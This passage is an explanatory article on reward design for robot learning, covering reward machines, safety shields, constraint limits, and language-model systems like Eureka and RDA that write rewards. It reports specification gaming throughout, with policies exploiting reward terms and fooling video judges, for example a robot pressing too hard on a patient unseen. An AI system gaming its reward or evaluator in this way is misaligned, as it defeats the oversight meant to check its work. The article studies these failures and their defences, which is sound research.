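| A not yet visited | Robot reaches A | A visited | 0 |
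| A not yet visited | Robot enters C | Run ends | 0 |
| A visited | Robot reaches B | Run ends | 1 |
| A visited | Robot enters C | Run ends | 0 |

The policy receives the current stage along with the state, so the robot can head for A or B from the same spot, depending on the stage. The learning algorithm can also use the stages to divide the task into parts, which often speeds up learning.

Designers can write the same instruction in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

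$$F(A \wedge F B) \wedge G\,\neg C$$

$F$ means "at some point from now on" and $G$ means "always", so the formula requires a visit to A, a visit to B at the same time or later, and no visit to C. Programs can translate some specifications of this kind into reward machines. A reward machine needs a reliable detector for each event. It also has a fixed number of stages, so it cannot count without limit.

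The machine in the table also does not make "never enter C" an absolute rule, because a robot that enters C loses only its chance of the final reward. If one route takes five steps with a 10% risk of entering C, and a safe one takes eight, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁴ = 0.59 and the safe one 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so the robot takes the risk.

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) divided the reward between two levels. A high-level reward scores the choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous one. A low-level reward scores each action and can depend on the current subtask. A language model wrote both from a description of the desired behaviour, and the researchers compared them with single rewards that the model wrote without information about subtasks. The table shows what share of the policies that completed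 the task also followed the instruction about order perfectly.

| Simulated task | Instruction about order | Single reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Deliver all supplies of one kind before starting another | 12.5% | 77% |
| Household | Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop ingredients in a given order | 10% | 93% |

In the first two tasks, the single reward could not depend on what the robot had delivered before, so those results mainly show the value of memory. The kitchen result is more informative, because a single reward could have expressed the chopping order, but only one of the generated rewards did so correctly. The division also helped with instructions about how to move. In the household task, the robot was supposed to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering eggs, but the single rewards penalised being close to the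 stool only when the robot picked the eggs up or put them down.

Thirty people watched videos from the rescue and kitchen tasks and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the robots followed the instructions. For the delivery order, ratings averaged 4.76 with the two-level reward and 2.42 with the single reward. The researchers supplied the list of subtasks in advance and did not test a physical robot.

### Blocking actions that would break a rule

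If a robot must not break a rule even while learning, designers can have a program check each action before the robot carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes such a program, called a shield. It either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both versions leave the robot free to do anything that does not risk breaking the rule. A robot trained with limits but no shield can still break them early in training. Kim and colleagues accepted this because their robots trained in simulation.

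A shield has to check further ahead than the robot's next movement. Suppose a car travelling towards a cliff at 20 metres per second can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a shield that acted only when the next movement would take the car over the edge would act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the robot chooses actions and the environment responds in the worst way the model allows. Their algorithm finds all the states from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, and the shield keeps the robot in those states.

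The guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres to stop. A shield that starts braking at 40 metres lets the car go over the edge at about 9 metres per second. A designer could assume a rate of 3 to be cautious, but the shield would then start braking 67 metres from the edge even on a dry road.

The model can be simple if it covers everything relevant to the rule. For the cliff, it needs only position, speed and braking. For a rule that a legged robot must never fall, it would have to include the robot's joints and every contact with the ground, so the shield would probably be much harder to compute.

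Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing shields assume the dynamics are known, which is seldom true. Their shield works with a set of possible transition probabilities and requires the robot to obey the rule with a chosen probability under the worst of them. They prove that it allows every policy that is safe in this sense and no others. When they estimate the set from data, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The estimated set can also become wrong if the floor or the robot changes after the data were collected.

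### What the limits still allow

Kim and colleagues and Roy and colleagues mostly set limits on averages, which allow individual violations. A robot that may touch things with its body 2.5% of the time can do so for 90 seconds in every hour, and all 90 could come from one bad fall. An average sliding speed of 0.2 metres per second permits 2 metres per second for a tenth of the time if the robot doesn't slide otherwise. Kim and colleagues found a limit of zero hard to satisfy when the policy and the world involve chance.

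Discounting can weaken a limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a limit on the discounted total hardly restricts what happens late in a run. Roy and colleagues avoid this by weighting every step equally when they measure the average.

A robot may also use all of what a limit allows. The delivery robot was allowed to slip on 6% of trips, and it did, although a dry route was always available. When Kim and colleagues tried an algorithm that ignores limits once the robot has met them, Raibo ended up exactly at four of its limits, to the precision they report. Their own method left a margin at all of them. Any margin measured in simulation can disappear on the physical robot if the simulated dynamics are wrong.

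Limits can also conflict. Roy and colleagues tested this by requiring the character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed, and the character did not recover when they replaced the requirement with a feasible one. Keeping the multipliers within a fixed total prevented the collapse, but it could not make the impossible requirement achievable. A multiplier that stays high may mean that the limits conflict, or only that the robot has not yet found the right behaviour. If the limits do conflict, the designer has to decide which one to relax and by how much, which is the kind of trade-off that the limits were supposed to avoid.

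A limit on slipping also doesn't prevent harms that nobody listed, and it can make them worse. If the dry detour passes the lift where wheelchair users need to turn, a stricter limit on slips will send the delivery robot there more often.

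## Can language models write and revise the reward?

Designers rarely get a reward or a set of limits right at the first attempt. They write one, train a policy, watch what it does and revise, a process called iterative reward design. People do this slowly, and participants in the study by Booth and colleagues tried only about four rewards each in an hour. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models for much of this work. The models can write a reward function as a short program and rewrite it after training, so one search can try 40 rewards or more.

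### One round of the loop

Many recent systems extend Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023. Eureka starts with a description of the task and the simulator's source code, which shows what quantities a reward can use. A language model uses these to write a batch of reward functions in Python, usually weighted sums of several terms. If the task comes from a benchmark that has its own reward, the researchers withhold that reward from the model.

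The next step is to screen the candidates, because training a policy on every one takes a lot of compute. The simplest check is that the code runs and returns a finite number. The CARD system also keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and skips any reward that fails to score the successful ones above the failed ones. Checks like this may filter out very little. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether each of roughly 600 candidates gave more reward to an expert's run than to a random policy's, and the test rejected none of them.

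The system then trains a separate policy on each remaining reward and evaluates it. Eureka uses a task score, such as the share of runs in which the robot succeeds. It keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and gives the language model a summary of how each term in that reward changed during training. If a term stayed near zero, for example, the robot may never have reached the situation that term rewards. The model uses the summary to write the next batch of rewards. With the published settings of five rounds with 16 rewards each, a search trains 80 policies.

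*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka for a robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions. All eight passed screening, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%, so the system could identify the best reward only by training all eight policies. Eureka kept that reward, whose terms included reaching and pressing the button, and the language model revised it.

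The task score is the fitness function in the reward design problem. A benchmark provides this score, but for a new task someone has to write it, or a person or a model has to judge the robot's behaviour instead.

### What improves the search

The same researchers compared Eureka and CARD with four other systems (REvolve, RF-Agent, R* and RDA) on 21 simulated tasks. One language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards in parallel, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. RDA did better on the fourth, in which humanoids walk and crawl. Otherwise no system consistently beat the rest.

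The four design choices that clearly helped, out of 30, are simple:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward, instead of at the end
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- including the last four turns of the exchange in the prompt.

Adding reward-design tips to the prompt and keeping a population of 16 rewards were among the choices with no clear benefit. The effects varied a lot between the nine tasks, so the experiment could have missed modest improvements.

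When Eureka could train only 16 policies per task, revising rewards over several rounds made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks compared with trying 16 rewards at once. On the other three, which included inserting a peg, trying all 16 at once did worst.

Later rounds mostly adjust the weights, and they do not bring the reward closer to the one the benchmark's designers wrote. In tests of four systems on the ten robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance between the two rewards fell significantly over five rounds in one of the 40 combinations of system and task and rose in ten. The search still improved the policies, and their scores had almost no correlation with the distance.

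### Hopping backwards for a high score

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips to find out whether high-scoring policies behaved as people would want. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. They did not know which system had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

Of 67 learned policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A search that kept the highest-scoring policy would therefore have kept an unnatural one. There were only two raters, both authors, and they agreed less about naturalness (a rank correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But these humanoids flailed so frantically that other raters would probably have agreed they were unnatural.

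Reinforcement learning often finds odd movements, so the researchers tested whether the training or the benchmark was at fault by scripting two policies themselves. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned rewards comparable to the learned policies'. For walking, the benchmark multiplies scores for an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. Hopping while facing backwards can score well on all three, so any thorough enough search could find it.

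The table compares the raters' view of completion with the benchmark's measurement of the same clip, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm on a table | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple moving bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

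The raters and the benchmark disagreed in opposite directions on the last two sets. The raters did not accept the humanoids' movements as walking or crawling, although the benchmark rewarded them. They rated the tasks with a patient more favourably than the benchmark did, because the robot's arm held a plausible pose and the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching its target. The itch-scratching policy that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kN was in this set, and nobody could have judged that force from the video.

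Most successes looked acceptable to the raters, who gave very low marks for naturalness to only 11 of the 75 clips they marked high for completion. Their verdicts also matched the benchmark well on tabletop tasks, where it is easy to see whether, for example, a drawer is open.

### A vision-language model as judge

Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, so a policy that throws a parcel to its destination can look as good as one that pushes it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds visual feedback from a vision-language model. The system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each. After training, the model views several runs of each policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the scores in words. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, then revises the subtask list and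 the reward code.

In one case, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal. It learned to lean on the package with its torso. The model gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box 0.5 and noted the weak hand contact. RDA then rewrote the reward for forward motion as

$$r_{\text{forward}} = r_{\text{progress}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

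where $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure the contact of each hand. If the left hand is firmly on the box and the right hand is off it, the smaller value is 0 and the robot earns nothing for moving the package. Multiplying by the average contact would still have paid half.

The package reached its goal every time from early in the search, when the alignment rating, which measures how well the robot followed the instruction, was only 0.30 out of 1. By the end the rating was 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's final policy. Selecting rewards by success rate alone would have provided no reason to continue the search.

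| Tasks | Measure | Benchmark's hand-written reward | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.08 | slightly above RDA | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Much of the gain comes from the video analysis. Lee and colleagues modified Eureka to start each round from the best policy so far, as RDA does, and its alignment on one tabletop and one humanoid task was 0.35. Adding the video analysis as well raised it to 0.82.

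The alignment grading is the weak point, because GPT-5 judged videos during the search and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the final policies, also from videos. If both models make the same mistakes, RDA could learn to exploit them and raise the final grades without improving alignment. The evidence on the requirement for contact with both hands is more convincing, because the simulator measures contact directly.

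When a task is split into subtasks, the reward for one subtask can again discourage the next. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it, much as the simulated arm had held on to its brick.

### Searching for a requested gait

The A1 robot trotted because trotting saved energy at its target speed. A designer who wants a trot at another speed, or a canter, has to specify that gait. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) searched for rewards that produce a movement style described in words, such as a four-legged robot pacing or a simulated creature crawling sideways like a crab.

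ROOT keeps every experiment in a tree. Each entry holds the reward code, the trained policy, the intended change, the measurements, a video model's description of the movement and the lesson drawn from the experiment. One language model proposes the next change, a second has to find at least one flaw in the proposal, and a third decides which earlier reward to revise and how. If a revision makes a promising gait worse, the search can return to the previous version.

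These records made a large difference. On three unusual movements, the full system averaged 51% on measures of foot coordination, compared with 11% without the history and 2% without either the history or the video feedback. RF-Agent also searches a tree of earlier rewards but had no consistent advantage among the six systems, so a tree may help only if its entries describe what the robot did.

People then compared clips from ROOT with clips from five rival systems, without knowing which was which, and chose the better match to the description. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the movement. The lower figure is close to the 50% expected by chance, and Sadikoglu and colleagues do not give the number of raters. Some comparisons were also easy for ROOT, because one rival, Eureka, scored below 2% on the coordination measure for all three movements.

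ROOT's trotting policy also worked on a physical Unitree Go2 without further training. In seven or eight straight-line trials per controller, it kept the diagonal pattern of a trot and had a more regular rhythm than the manufacturer's controller or one trained with a hand-written reward. The manufacturer's controller synchronised the diagonal legs more closely.

### How often are generated rewards gamed?

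In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures among rewards that Eureka and a later system, URDP, generated for 20 simulated tasks with two robot hands. With 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, the policy earned a high reward while failing the task. They call this specification gaming. Another 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal, so both reward and success stayed near zero.

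In one case, the language model's reward for opening a pair of scissors included a term for the scissors being open. The robot gamed it by holding them slightly open, collecting that term's reward without finishing the task. The term looks sensible in the code, and a person might well have written it.

At a gaming rate of 10.4%, a batch of 16 rewards has about an 83% chance of including at least one that the robot games (1 − 0.896¹⁶, if the failures are independent). This does little harm when the system can measure success, because a policy that games its reward fails at the task and the system discards that reward. But the 10.4% leaves out policies that exploit the measure of success itself, so the humanoid that threw its parcel would count as a success.

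To avoid bad terms from the start, Yang and colleagues trained 4,200 policies on 14 tasks with varying weights on the reward terms, and used the results to map which terms affect success. A language model then wrote rewards for six new tasks, leaving out terms with no path to success in the map. These rewards worked about as well as those from systems that revise over several rounds. The preparation took about 50 hours on eight processors, while Eureka takes about four hours of revision for each new task, so the method would save time overall after about 13 tasks.

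The researchers do not report how often robots game the rewards their method produces. They tested those rewards on recordings of people operating a real robot, and the rewards scored the successful run above the failed one in 96.5% of pairs. Rewards written without the map did so in 53.9%, barely better than chance. However, the recordings show only what people did, and a policy trained on the reward might find a way to game it that they don't show, as with the Mirage reward, which looked perfect on expert runs.

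### What a judge has to observe

A judge can reward only what it can detect, and the ratings of ROOT and competing systems show how much a judge can miss in a video. Three vision-language models rated each system's trot from video, and a program measured the trot from the simulator's records.

| System | Rating from video (out of 5) | Measured trot |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
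| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The measurement multiplies four scores, for staying up, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. One bad score is enough to lower the product, so a low result does not prove that the feet moved in the wrong order. But it does show that something was badly wrong with a trot that the models rated almost as highly as the best one.

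Some requirements need a sensor reading, or its simulated equivalent, alongside the video:

| Requirement | What the video can hide | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch an itch gently | How hard the tool presses | Contact force |
| Walk at a set speed | Speed, especially with an odd gait | Measured forward velocity |
| Trot | Which feet touch down together | A contact record for each foot |
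| Push a box with both hands | A hand behind the box or the body | Contact at each hand |

Sampling frames can also hide brief events. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model judged 20 evenly spaced frames from a run. For a run of 1,000 steps, that is one frame every 50 steps, so a jolt lasting ten steps would appear in about one run in five. The peak force over the whole run would always show the jolt.

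A reading is useful only if the judge can distinguish acceptable values from unacceptable ones. A model given a reading of 3,000 newtons, for example, must be able to identify that force as harmful to a patient. If the designers know the limit in advance, they can impose it as a constraint during training and use the judge for qualities that are harder to measure.

The judge also has to detect when a clip doesn't show enough to score. In the rating study, a vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves, and then re-rendered them. People's confidence was not a reliable guide to their errors. The two authors' low-confidence ratings were no further from the benchmark score than their medium-confidence ones, although the sample was too small to settle the point.

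### More trials against the same judge

The strongest argument for automation is that extra attempts help. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of rewards per round from one to eight, success on their two test tasks rose from 0.20 to 1.00 and alignment from 0.46 to 0.84. A person who can make only four attempts may settle for a reward that merely works. Automated search needs a moderate amount of computation. In the comparison of six systems, a humanoid search took an average of about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and no engineer had to adjust weights.

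But a longer search also gives the robot more chances to fool the judge. Suppose one generated reward in ten produces behaviour the designers would endorse. Suppose also that about one in ten is gamed, as with Eureka's rewards, and that a video judge misses a fifth of the gamed ones, or 2% of all rewards.

| Rewards tried | Chance of at least one good policy | Chance of at least one that fools the judge |
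|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | about 80% |

With 80 attempts, the search will probably produce both, and the outcome depends on which one the judge scores higher. If that is the gamed policy, making more attempts won't correct the judge's error.

Judges also seem to be least accurate on good policies, so they become worse at choosing between policies as a long search improves them. In the rating study, the vision-language model was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On high-scoring ones, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Flaws in the benchmark could explain part of that gap, but the human raters differed from the same scores by only about 0.23.

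The researchers expect stronger language models to widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness, but they did not test this hypothesis by varying the model. RDA's results suggest the opposite for faults that a camera can show, since its later rounds made the humanoid follow the instruction more closely. More rounds with the same video feedback would not guide the search to correct faults that a camera cannot show, such as excessive force.

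Designers can keep most of the benefit by automating the search and judging the result on evidence the search didn't use. A separate reward based on patients' preferences exposed the policy that pressed too hard, and foot-contact records exposed the bad trots. People can also review a small part of the search. In a Gran Turismo system that Ma, Seno and colleagues described in 2025, models compare the trained agents and a person comments only on each round's winner, so five rounds require reviewing five policies instead of 40. A reviewer would immediately notice a humanoid hopping backwards, but would need the force readings to notice the robot hurting its patient.
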